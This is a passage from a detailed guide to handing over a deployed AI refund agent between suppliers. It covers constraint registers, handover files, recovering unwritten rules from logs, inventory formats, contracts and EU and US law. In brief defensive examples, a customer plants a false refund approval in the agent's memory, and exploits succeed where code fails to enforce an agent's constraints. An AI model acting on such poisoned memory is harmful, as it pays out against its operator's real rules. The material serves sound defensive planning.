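A constraint can disappear in the same way if it shares a summary with something that has to go. The receiving organisation should therefore ask for the constraints first and the deletion second:

1. The transferring organisation searches the memory store and the transcripts for constraints, and copies them into the constraint register.
2. It removes the messages and documents that must not move.
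3. A model writes new notes from what remains, and the software builds a new search index. The old notes and the old index stay behind.
4. A tester asks the new agent directly about the removed material, and about each constraint.

Building a new store avoids tracing every copy in the old one, which is usually impossible if nobody recorded the sources at the time. It requires the raw history, and the old store still needs to be deleted on a date the parties agree on. Ameur and colleagues found that deleting a memory in mem0, an open-source memory program, wrote the memory's old text into a history table, so a deletion certificate should also cover logs and backups.

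One direct question is usually enough for the fourth step. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, nearly every successful recovery came on the first question. The tester should read the full replies instead of relying on an automatic score. In one set-up, the scoring program checked the wrong field and recorded no recoveries from two models, although about three-quarters of their replies contained the secret.

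Raw history makes repair possible, but it is also the most sensitive part of the memory. Goyal and Ray suggest keeping an encrypted copy, where policy allows, with limited access and a deletion date. In an outsourcing deal, the client could hold that copy, so that no supplier has to keep it and the next supplier can still use it.

### The refund agent: the disputed account

In the invented example, the saved note about the disputed account reads "Take no action on account 58213 until dispute settled." If the outgoing supplier exports only the system prompt and the customer records, the incoming supplier's agent will treat the account like any other, and might pay a refund that the customer's lawyer later presents as an admission of fault.

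The retailer asks the outgoing supplier to search the agent's notes and transcripts for words such as "don't", "until", "except" and "leave". The search turns up the note and the session in which the supervisor typed the order. The retailer's legal team confirms that the dispute is still open. It also finds that the old model's note left out the supervisor's added instruction to send any message from this customer to the lawyers the same day.

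The same search finds a note on another account, "customer approved for refunds without photos". The note is based on a message from the customer, and nobody at the retailer approved such refunds, so the note is not transferred.

The retailer enforces the order by marking the account as "on hold" in its own order system, which blocks refunds on held accounts and sends the customer's messages to the legal team. If the order were only in the new agent's memory, the agent would have to find it at the right moment, and a search prompted by "Where is my money for the kettle?" might not return a note about a dispute. Like the £200 limit in the payment system, the hold will stay in place if the retailer changes supplier again.

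The incoming supplier doesn't need to know what the dispute is about. Its agent sees only that the account is on hold, and the lawyer's letter stays with the retailer. The register entry lists the legal team as the hold's owner and the end of the dispute as the condition for lifting it. The entry also sets a review every three months, in case nobody remembers to lift the hold.

To test the hold, the retailer marks an invented customer's account in the same way and sends the new agent a polite request for a £40 refund. The order system should block the payment, and the message should reach the legal team that day.

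## Documenting inherited behaviour

The retailer recovered the order about the disputed account because someone thought to search for it, but a receiving organisation can't search for rules it doesn't know exist. It needs a handover file that explains how the agent behaves and why, and a way to use the logs to work out whatever the file leaves out.

### The handover file

The file has seven parts.

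| Part | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact version of the model, harness, prompt, connectors, embedding model and search index, with the date each came into use |
| Constraint register | Every limit on the agent, in the table described below |
| Reasons | The complaint, law, contract or accident behind each constraint, where the register has room for only a line |
| Known failures and incidents | What went wrong, how often, what anyone changed afterwards and what remains unfixed |
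| Evaluation sets | The test questions, expected answers and scoring method, with dated results for each version of the agent |
| Change history | Who changed what, when and why, including changes that someone later reversed |
| Supervisors' habits | What people check, correct or do by hand without any written instruction |

Zhao and Zhao record the versions in a manifest, which lists each one with its checksum and need not contain any private data. A customer can't calculate a checksum for a model that runs on a vendor's servers, so it should record the vendor's full version identifier instead. A label such as "latest" is no use, because it may point to a different model next month.

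Morgan Lewis advises customers to obtain past test results together with the evaluation sets. Suppose the new agent handles 91 of 100 test complaints correctly. Without the old results, the customer cannot tell whether that is better or worse than before, or whether the nine failures are new. Mayer Brown adds that knowledge about running an agent may also be recorded in monitoring rules and runbooks, which are written procedures for routine jobs and faults.

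Supervisors' habits are the hardest part to collect, because people stop noticing what they do every day. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers at a large Chinese delivery company who decided appeals about damaged parcels. They began a comment with "C:" to reassign liability, which amounted to approving the appeal, but no documentation mentioned this. Interviewers will probably learn more by asking supervisors to talk through last week's cases than by asking for their rules, and they have to do this before the supervisors leave.

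Whether the receiving organisation can demand the file depends on contract and law, and a complete-looking file may still be wrong.

### The constraint register

The register would benefit from a column listing the facts each check needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The request looks harmless, but whether company policy allows it depends on who the recipient is and what the folder is for, and the agent can see neither. If a transfer cuts the agent off from such a fact, the rule stops working even though its wording has not changed.

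The "where enforced" column should name the specific system or file that enforces each constraint, or read "prompt only" if the constraint is just a sentence in a prompt. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 496 places where the code of 40 agent systems calls a model. The surrounding code failed to enforce 63% of the constraints the researchers expected there, and only 5.3% of the calls had all the expected constraints enforced. A small code fix stopped all 38 exploits the researchers had triggered. The "prompt only" entries therefore also serve as a list of repairs to consider.

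Much of the first draft of the register can come from written material. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool designed to extract only the rules stated in an agent's prompt and tool descriptions. *AgenTest* (2026) links each rule to its source passage, then uses a model to check every uncited passage for missed rules. People can do the same by hand. AgenTest also uses a model to guess at unstated rules from its general knowledge of the business. Those guesses are useful questions for the supervisors, but they shouldn't enter the register until someone confirms them.

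When a constraint ends, its row should stay in the register with an end date. Otherwise the next owner may find the old rule in a transcript and reinstate it.

### Recovering behaviour nobody wrote down

The remaining rules have to come from the logs and from the people who ran the agent.

1. Sort the logs by type of decision, such as paid, refused, passed to a person or sent back for more information, and sample each type separately. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases misses it completely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Keeping that below 5% takes about 3 ÷ *p* cases, so 30 for a behaviour seen in one case in ten and 300 for one in a hundred. Separate samples help with rare types. If schools send one complaint in 200, a random 300 will include only one or two of them.

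2. Look for regularities, and write each as a statement that a case could contradict, such as "the agent never refunds a broken item without a photo". Then search the rest of the logs for exceptions. Cases where a supervisor overruled the agent deserve the closest reading, since they show where a person drew a line. One sighting isn't a pattern. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system for analysing agent logs, forbids generalising from a comparison of fewer than 20 runs and reserves "high" confidence for more than 100.

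3. Show the operators real cases, including the exceptions, and ask whether anyone intended the behaviour. It is better to ask two people separately, because one person can easily invent a sensible reason for an accident. An approval in the log doesn't settle the question. Zha and colleagues warn that their auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding, so some of their agreement may have come from the recommendation.

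4. Turn each answer into an entry.

| What the operators say | What it becomes | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended it, and it must continue | Constraint | Add it to the register, with an owner and a test |
| It is a mistake | Defect | Add it to the known failures, and check whether anyone has come to rely on it |
| Nobody asked for it, but it does no harm | Accepted habit | Describe it in the file, and let the new agent differ |

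### How accurate recovered rules are

The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists inferring safety rules from agent logs as an open research problem. Studies so far have recovered some kinds of rule much better than others.

The order of an agent's steps is the easiest thing to recover. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced the logs from twelve public datasets to small maps, with 7 to 43 states, of which action can follow which. On three sets of customer-service tasks, the maps accounted for every step in runs that had not been used to build them. A single map built from four models' runs also fitted each model perfectly, which suggests that the harness, tools and tasks determine the order more than the model does. A receiving organisation that rebuilds the harness can therefore expect the order to change.

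But the maps use only the names of actions, so a £20 refund and a £900 refund look identical. The method also discards most transitions that occur only once, to remove noise, so the maps could omit an order about a single disputed account.

Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, which implies that nobody can, in general, identify a set of rules from examples of permitted behaviour alone. If an agent has never refunded a gift card, such refunds may be banned, or no customer may have asked for one. Refusals and overrides help because they give examples of what is not permitted.

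Records of an agent's behaviour may not reveal the exact amounts and durations in its rules. *Trace2ST* (2026) had a language model reconstruct programs for industrial controllers from records of their inputs and outputs. Of 47 programs, 43 reproduced the original record exactly, and average agreement on new records was 94%. In an earlier trial, though, the model set a timer to 1 second when the true value was 1.5, because the record showed only a minimum. Similarly, if the largest refund an agent issued without approval was £170 and the smallest it issued with approval was £240, the limit could be anywhere between them, and someone has to look it up or ask.

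Research on access rules is older, and it shows how much the labels in a log can matter. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tested methods for recovering rules from artificial logs of two invented companies, each with nine known rules. A standard older method recovered 53% to 58% of the rules and produced a policy four to five times too long. A language model recovered all the rules from one log, but only a third once the researchers replaced the field names and values with meaningless codes. From the other company's log, which had plenty of examples of every rule, the model recovered 78% with or without the codes. An organisation that anonymises its logs before handing them over should remove people's details but keep the column names.

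Language models are less dependable when they do all the work of deriving access rules. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) found them too erratic to use alone on large systems, partly because they sometimes wrote rules that wrongly granted access. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) used a fixed algorithm to find the rules and a model to explain them, an approach that also seems sensible for agent logs.

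Rules of judgement are the hardest to document. Zha and colleagues recorded 555 appeals handled by two expert auditors, and a model turned the usable records into 62 rules. Five models using these rules decided an average of 69.2% of test cases correctly, compared with 70.3% without rules. Experts then spent about 70 hours correcting the rules over eight rounds. This raised the average to 78.9%, but it was measured on the same cases that had guided the corrections. On 139 new cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2% with the corrected rules and 82.7% without any rules.

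The company also ran the rules as ordinary software, which was 76.8% to 79.6% accurate on three sets of real cases, compared with 74.6% to 76.6% for approving every appeal. The gain in accuracy is small, although approving every appeal would never catch a bad claim. The corrections still revealed conventions such as the "C:" prefix. When an experienced member of staff replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree, accuracy fell to about 67%, so a receiving organisation should be careful about simplifying rules it has just recovered.

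The best figures come from the narrower task of correcting existing rules rather than finding rules from nothing. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 291 logged runs, which people had marked safe or unsafe, to correct safety rules that experts had written. The corrected rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents that control robots. For a receiving organisation, even a rough register of rules from the old operators is probably more useful than a much larger log.

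### What the standard formats can record

A shared file format would let the receiving organisation's software read the handover file and compare it with the agent the organisation has built. Several formats meet part of this need.

#### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the components in software. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations raised the recommended minimum from seven fields to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. The new minimum covers AI systems, but its fields record details about components, such as licences and checksums, and not what the software may do.

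The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published optional extra inventory elements for AI. They include the model's version and known limitations, the flow of data between components, and a "security controls" element that can describe access controls and filters on input and output. No element is specifically for an agent's instructions, its saved notes or the actions that need approval. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. Allan Friedman, who used to lead CISA's work on these inventories, liked many of the G7 categories but told Infosecurity Magazine that many are "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations.

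Two main formats hold such inventories. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has an AI profile that the project describes as covering a model's architecture, training data, performance and dependencies. The profile also has a field for whether the system can act without human involvement, which takes "yes", "no" or "no answer". The refund agent's £200 limit doesn't fit in that field, because the agent acts alone below that amount and needs human involvement above it. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for safety, services and operations in a version released for testing.

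CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, is closer to what a transfer needs. In the 1.x versions, a company can attach its own named properties to a component, and *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, an unfinished OWASP specification, uses this method to describe an agent. Another company's software can read these properties but not interpret them. The CycloneDX project plans to add dedicated fields in version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026. A file will declare what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve, and will separately record what the agent has been observed doing. Each finding will include its evidence, its date and who made it. A receiving organisation could then see, for example, that the seller declared a £200 refund limit but an auditor observed a £900 refund.

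*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory of what an agent is authorised to do, with fields for tool permissions, credential scope, approval rules, memory retention and logging. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the files, such as removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. They changed only the files, so the test did not cover agents whose behaviour no longer matches what their files declare. The format stores a checksum of the prompt instead of its text, so a reader can tell that the prompt has changed but not what changed, such as whether someone deleted a ban on legal advice.

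#### Agent descriptions and system cards

Formats for describing agents hold more of the text itself. Open Agent Specification, which Oracle published in 2025, sets out an agent's instructions, model settings, tools and workflows so that different harnesses can run the agent. It describes how to build the agent, so it leaves out what a running agent has learned. Letta's Agent File saves a working agent, including its prompt, message history, tools, rules about the order of tool calls, and the memory blocks that are always in its context. The first version, also from 2025, left out the larger archive that the agent searches when needed, and that archive could easily contain an old exception.

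AGENTS.md is a plain text file of instructions for coding agents. It has no required fields, so it can hold any constraint and the reason for it, but software can't reliably identify the constraints. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what the model refuses to do. The card is often the only written evidence of limits that come from training, though it describes the model in general rather than a particular customer's agent.

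| Format | Limits it can record | Limits it has no specific place for |
|---|---|---|
| G7 elements | Access controls and filters, in general terms | Instructions, saved notes, approval amounts |
| SPDX AI profile | Whether the system can act alone; the model's limitations | Individual permissions, instructions, saved notes |
| CycloneDX 2.0, as announced | Allowed actions and tools, approval points | Saved notes and vendor filter settings, which the announcement doesn't mention |
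| AgentRiskBOM | Tool permissions, credential scope, approval rules | The wording of instructions, individual notes |
| Open Agent Specification | Instructions, tools, fixed workflows | Notes saved in use, settings in a vendor's account |
| Agent File | Instructions, core memory, order of tool calls | Permissions set in other systems, vendor filters |
| AGENTS.md | Anything written as text | None, but no limit has a field of its own |
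| System card | Trained refusals, as test results | Anything specific to one customer |

For now the register has to be a separate document. A spreadsheet is enough, with the inventory and the agent description attached to it.

### The refund agent: the completed register

In the invented example, the retailer and the incoming supplier sample the old agent's decisions and find three patterns. The agent asks for a photo whenever a customer reports damage to an item worth more than £50. It never refunds an order paid for partly with a gift card. It apologises twice in almost every message.

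The outgoing supplier's supervisors say they introduced the photo rule after a run of false claims, so it becomes a constraint. The gift-card pattern is a defect, because the agent learned to refuse refunds that the old payment tool couldn't split. The retailer has to find the customers who are still owed that money. Nobody asked for the second apology, so the new agent can omit it.

The photo rule joins the six constraints the retailer already knew about, which now read as follows.

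| Constraint | Reason | Where enforced | Facts needed | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give no legal advice | The old model quoted consumer law to a customer | Prompt only | The written returns policy | Retailer's customer service manager | Ask past questions about legal rights, and argue with the answers; a person reads the replies |
| Pay no refund above £200 without human approval | The same limit applies to the retailer's junior staff | Retailer's payment system | Refunds already paid on the order | Retailer's finance team | Request £900 at once, then as five refunds of £180 |
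| Have no access to card numbers | No task needs them | "Complaints" role in the customer database | The account's role | Retailer's database administrator | Try to read an invented customer's card number with the agent's credential |
| Take no action on account 58213 | Legal hold | Retailer's order system | Whether the hold is still on | Retailer's legal team, which reviews it every three months | Request £40 on an invented account with the same hold |
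| Refuse to help with fraud | The old model refused without being told to | Signature check in the order system; otherwise the prompt and the new model's training | The carrier's delivery record | Retailer's fraud team | Send the dishonest requests that the old model refused |
| Filter abusive requests | Angry customers need help, and staff need warning of threats | New vendor's filter, in the incoming supplier's account | The message | Incoming supplier's service manager | Send messages that the old filter blocked or only just allowed |

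The incoming supplier will read this table, so the legal team keeps the full reason for the hold in its own copy. The retailer, not either supplier, keeps the master register. The outgoing supplier's supervisors check it line by line before their contract ends.

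## What contracts and law require to be handed over

The retailer needs the outgoing supplier's prompts, notes and logs to complete its register. Whether the supplier must hand them over depends mainly on the contract. EU law gives extra rights to customers of cloud services, to banks and to organisations that take over high-risk AI, but most of these rights cover data or continuity of service, not the limits on an agent.

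### Exit terms in supplier contracts

Law firms largely agree on which terms a customer should ask for, but their articles don't show what contracts contain. None of the articles discussed here reports how often suppliers accept those terms.

Morgan Lewis and Mayer Brown differ most over ownership. Morgan Lewis classes prompts, workflows, evaluation sets, search indexes and guardrails made for the customer as "customer-developed artifacts", which the provider should return when the contract ends. Mayer Brown expects more resistance from integrators, whose business depends on reusing prompts and methods across clients. It thinks the customer has a strong case for restricting reuse where the material gives the customer a strategic advantage, contains its confidential information or would create a weakness if another client had it. Guardrails often meet the last test, since anyone who can read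 a refund agent's rules can look for a way round them.

Ownership may also be worth less than it appears. Mayer Brown notes that US copyright doesn't protect material an AI generated without enough human authorship, so a supplier that used AI to write the prompts may have no copyright to assign. For a transfer, a customer mainly needs a copy of the prompts and permission to use them, which a supplier may grant even if it refuses to give up ownership.

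| Subject | What the firms advise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transition help | Morgan Lewis suggests a fixed period, agreed rates or a bundle of hours, and a short run-off of the old service | The hours run out while people are still working out why rules exist |
| Replacement supplier | Morgan Lewis wants an express duty to cooperate, including knowledge transfer and help with connectors | The replacement is often a competitor, so the old supplier does the minimum |
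| Logs | Mayer Brown wants access to continue for a "reasonable tail period" after termination | The period is shorter than the time customers have to sue |
| Deletion | Morgan Lewis wants deletion from backups and subcontractors where feasible, with a written certificate | The supplier deletes the only record of a constraint |

The last two rows can conflict. A customer in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, and the retailer may need the old agent's logs to defend itself. But a standard deletion clause could require the supplier to destroy them within weeks. The contract should therefore require the supplier to export the logs, give the retailer time to check that they are complete and readable, and only then delete its own copy.

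A supplier may be unable to return some material. SCL warns that a customer's data may be impossible to extract from a data lake, which pools data from many sources, and that training data may belong to several third parties. A customer can avoid this by requiring separate storage from the start, but it then loses any benefit from improvements based on other customers' data.

The supplier may not control the model either. In *AI agents*, Mottau and McNamara advise customers to check the third-party terms that outsourcing suppliers try to pass on, because these can undercut what the customer negotiated. For example, a supplier can promise six months of transition help, but the model's vendor could still retire the model in the third month.

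Most exit clauses cover handing over copies of things. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) also suggests writing the constraints into the contract itself. A "delegation of authority" lists what the agent may and may not do, and "policy guardrails" set out how it must work, including when it must stop and ask a person. The supplier warrants that the agent will stay within both. The customer then has a copy of these limits even if the supplier hands over nothing, and can put them in the next supplier's contract. These written limits will miss anything people added later in conversation, so the parties need to update them from the constraint register.

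### Buying a company or its assets

In an acquisition, the seller usually wants to finish the deal and leave, so the buyer has to use the investigation before signing, called due diligence, to find out what it needs. For each of the agent's seven parts, the buyer should ask whether the seller owns it, licenses it or borrows it from another company in its group. Obhan and Chimni recommend this kind of mapping and include the employees who understand how the parts work together.

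A UK merger case shows how much employees' know-how can matter. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the core team of the AI company Inflection and took a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, without buying the company. The Competition and Markets Authority still decided that it could review the arrangement as a merger, then cleared it. If merger law can treat know-how as part of a business, a buyer shouldn't assume that the know-how comes with the code. The sale agreement can name the people who supervise the agent and require the seller to make them available for a few months.

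| | Buying shares | Buying assets |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor contracts | Stay with the company, unless a vendor can end them on a change of control | Usually need the vendor's consent or a new contract |
| Liability for what the agent has done | Stays with the company, which the buyer now owns | Usually stays with the seller, unless the buyer agrees to take it on or the law transfers it |
| What the agreement must list | Anything the company borrowed from its old group | Every part by name, including saved notes, logs and evaluation sets |

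A seller also gives warranties, which are statements of fact in the contract. If one is false and the buyer loses money as a result, the buyer can claim damages. Software sellers ordinarily warrant that the software works and that they own it. For an agent, a buyer could also ask the seller to warrant that the register includes every constraint the seller knows of, that nobody has removed a constraint in the past year without recording it, and that the seller may lawfully transfer the memory store.

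A warranty can entitle the buyer to compensation for a missing limit, but it doesn't restore the limit. Sellers also narrow warranties to what they know, cap their liability and set a deadline for claims. The greater benefit probably comes before signing, when the seller has to list the exceptions to each warranty. Someone then has to ask the supervisors whether the register is complete.

If the agent depends on the seller's systems, the buyer can negotiate a temporary service agreement, under which the seller keeps running those systems for some months after the sale. The agreement needs to name the safety services separately, because "hosting" may cover the server the agent runs on but not the central filter or the staff who read its alerts. It should also bar the seller from changing the settings of these services without notice, and require it to keep each service running until the buyer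 has tested a replacement.

### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers in the EU a right to switch between cloud services. Its text on EUR-Lex sets out what every contract must allow:

1. The customer gives notice, which the contract can't require to be longer than two months.
2. The provider then has up to 30 days to help the customer switch, while keeping the service running. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, but must justify the delay. The customer can extend the period once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
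3. The customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
4. The provider erases the data.

Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge what the switch costs them. After that, they can't charge for switching, though they can still charge for extra help the customer requests and for ending a fixed-term contract early.

#### Which AI services it covers

The EU Data Act covers "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of adjustable computing resources. It doesn't mention AI agents, but Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that these services include models that businesses pay for by usage, and platforms such as Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock. An ordinary consumer chatbot probably isn't covered, because its user pays for answers, not computing.

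A service built mostly for one customer is exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on switching charges. Its provider must still export the data in a machine-readable format, according to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026).

Outsourcing creates a bigger gap because a supplier hired to handle a company's complaints normally holds the contract for the AI platform, and therefore the right to switch. The company can require the supplier, by contract, to use that right on the company's behalf.

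#### Whether an agent's configuration is exportable

The Act lets customers take two kinds of material. "Exportable data" means the service's input and output data, plus metadata that the customer's use helped to generate. It excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. "Digital assets" are things the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider. The Act's introduction lists metadata about settings, security and access rights among these assets, as does the Commission's FAQ.

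An agent's configuration therefore seems to be covered if the customer created it. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads "digital assets" more narrowly, as essentially content that the customer uploaded, so settings chosen in a vendor's dashboard might not qualify. The customer could still argue that these settings are metadata generated by its use of the service, which would make them exportable data instead.

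| Part of the agent | Likely position under the Data Act |
|---|---|
| Instructions the customer wrote | Exportable |
| Instructions the provider wrote | Not exportable if they are a trade secret or protected by intellectual property rights |
| Permissions and approval rules the customer set | Probably exportable, as a description of the settings |
| Filter thresholds the customer set | Probably exportable, unless releasing them would expose a security weakness |
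| The agent's saved notes | Probably exportable, as output |
| The vendor's default settings | Doubtful, because the customer never set them |
| Filtering software, the model and its trained refusals | Not exportable |

A provider could use the security exception to withhold the settings a receiving organisation most needs. The exception covers data about the service's integrity and security if exporting it would expose the provider to cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Exporting a customer's choice of "medium" for a filter would hardly do that, but exporting the provider's list of blocked phrases might.

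The entry for saved notes is also open to argument. Gauci says the Act gives no access to model outputs as such, citing a passage that excludes information derived by complex proprietary algorithms. That passage concerns data from connected products such as cars, whereas the switching rules expressly include output data. The Commission's FAQ isn't binding, so the courts may have to settle these questions.

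The Act requires the contract to list everything the customer can take, so a customer can reduce the uncertainty by reading that list before signing. If it includes "customer data" but not "agent settings", the customer should ask then for the settings to be added.

The Commission says the Act doesn't require the old provider to help rebuild the customer's service at the new provider. If the old provider hands over a file recording that refunds above £200 need approval, it has met its duty even if no system at the new provider reads the file.

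#### Changes under discussion

The EU is negotiating amendments to the Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), the Commission wants to exempt contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties if they are for custom-made services or with small or medium-sized providers. Draft opinions from two European Parliament committees would delete these exemptions, on the grounds that they would lock customers in and encourage providers to relabel ordinary services as custom-made.

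The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the existing rules remain in force for now. The Commission has also drafted voluntary model clauses for cloud contracts, which BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025) describes as aimed particularly at smaller companies.

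### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that developed it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Handling ordinary refunds is not a high-risk use.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation that takes over a system can become its provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company that inherits an agent for scheduling interviews and starts using it to reject applicants would become its provider in the third way.

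Changing the model could count as a substantial modification. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition, which covers a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose a buyer moves a recruitment agent to a model that the seller never assessed, and the new model is less accurate for some groups of applicants. The buyer would probably become the provider and need its own risk assessment, technical documentation and human oversight arrangements.

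The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring someone to explain an agent's constraints. However, the original provider can still protect its trade secrets, and the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts it from this duty if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The new provider must have adequate safeguards, but they don't have to be the same as the original ones.

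These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An organisation that takes over a recruitment agent before the duties apply can still ask for the information by contract, since it will need it once they do.

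### Banks and US federal agencies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires these firms to document and test an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period. The contract must also provide for the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes.

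Unlike the Data Act, DORA puts the duty on the customer. A bank has to identify an alternative and plan the move, so a supplier's promise isn't enough. DORA doesn't mention an agent's constraints, but a bank whose new agent approved loans without the old checks would struggle to show that it had met its regulatory duties.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against dependence on one AI vendor. Its memorandum M-25-22 calls for contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and pricing. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it would not have governed the Defense Department's move away from Claude on classified networks. Model portability could help an agency that paid for a custom model, but a vendor is unlikely to hand over a commercial one.

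| Rule | Data | Continuity | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Yes | Yes, during the notice and transition periods | Only as a description of settings, where these are exportable |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | No general right | No | Indirectly, through information about high-risk systems |
| DORA | Yes, including in insolvency | Yes, with a tested plan | Not named |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Yes, through contract terms | Partly, through knowledge transfer | Not named |

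### When the supplier becomes insolvent

All these rights depend on a supplier that can still perform its duties. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents, built by a small company called AllHere under a contract worth up to $6 million. By June, AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave. The district turned the chatbot off that month, saying AllHere no longer had people to supervise it. The district had paid AllHere about $3 million. In August AllHere filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors.

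The lost safeguard consisted of people, so the district noticed its absence and stopped the system. That was the correct decision, but a right to transition help would have been of little use, because no one was left to provide it.

US bankruptcy law weakens such rights further. The trustee can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties, and in a Chapter 7 case the law normally treats the contract as rejected if the trustee does nothing for 60 days. The customer can then claim damages, but usually as an unsecured creditor, and may recover very little. It generally can't force the trustee to export a memory store or explain a prompt. In England, a liquidator can similarly disclaim an unprofitable contract.

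Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for intellectual property by letting a customer that holds a licence keep using what it licensed, provided it keeps paying. The customer can also enforce a related agreement to deposit the material with a third party. But it can't demand maintenance or new versions, and a customer that only had access to an online service may not hold such a licence.

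In escrow, the supplier deposits its code and other material with an independent third party, which releases them to the customer if certain events happen.

| What the customer loses | Whether escrow can replace it |
|---|---|
| Harness code and prompts | Yes, if the deposit is recent and someone has checked that the software runs |
| Constraint register, settings and test results | Yes, as documents; someone must rebuild the settings |
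| Memory store | Yes, from regular encrypted copies, where data protection law allows |
| Access to the model | No; the customer needs its own contract with a vendor |
| The vendor's filters | No |
| Credentials for other systems | No; the owners of those systems should issue new ones |
| Supervisors | No |

A deposit's release conditions matter as much as its contents. AllHere lost most of its staff about two months before it filed for bankruptcy, so a deposit released only on a bankruptcy filing would have come too late. A better condition is a failure that the customer can observe, such as several days without support or human review.

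Even with a perfect deposit, Los Angeles could not have restarted Ed safely the next day, because the district would also have needed staff to watch the conversations and engineers who could run unfamiliar code. A customer can depend much less on the promises of a small supplier that may have closed if it holds the model contract in its own name, receives the prompts and logs every month, and trains a few of its own employees to supervise the agent.

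Insolvency can also allow data to be transferred more freely than the customer would like. A buyer may want the records without the promises attached to them, as in the sale of Character.AI's chats.

### Who answers for harm after the transfer

People harmed by an agent will usually claim against the organisation they dealt with. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company can't escape such a claim by showing that it inherited the agent, though it can try to recover the money from someone else.

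Mayer Brown suggests that responsibility between the organisations should follow control, so whoever had the right and the practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk. It accepts that this is hard to apply when a failure has several causes, such as a change in the model combined with poor data. It also suggests that indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, should exclude actions that the customer's own staff approved. A receiving organisation whose reviewers approve everything without reading it would then have to pay for their mistakes.

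Liability caps can leave much of a loss uncovered because they usually depend on the supplier's fees, which may be small compared with the harm an agent can do. SCL expects some contracts to set a separate, higher cap for breaches caused by AI.

A transfer complicates liability because a fault can arise before the handover and cause harm after it. Suppose a customer plants a false approval in the agent's memory in May, the agent is transferred in June, and it pays out in July. The receiving organisation controlled the agent when it paid, but the transferring organisation failed to keep the false approval out. A sensible contract would divide liability by the date the agent acted, not the date of the complaint, but make the transferring organisation pay for defects it knew about and didn't disclose. Both organisations would need the logs to prove their case.

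EU product liability law will give people who suffer injury or property damage another route to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. An organisation that gives an inherited agent a new model and harness could therefore take on the manufacturer's liability. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused refund.

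### The refund agent: what the retailer can demand

In the invented example, none of these laws helps the retailer much. It is British, so it can't use the Data Act unless it is also a customer in the EU, and even then the supplier holds the platform contract. The rules for banks and high-risk uses don't apply, because the retailer isn't a bank and refunds aren't a high-risk use. Its old contract requires the supplier to return "customer data", which covers the complaints but arguably not the prompt. The contract also doesn't settle who owns the note about the disputed account.

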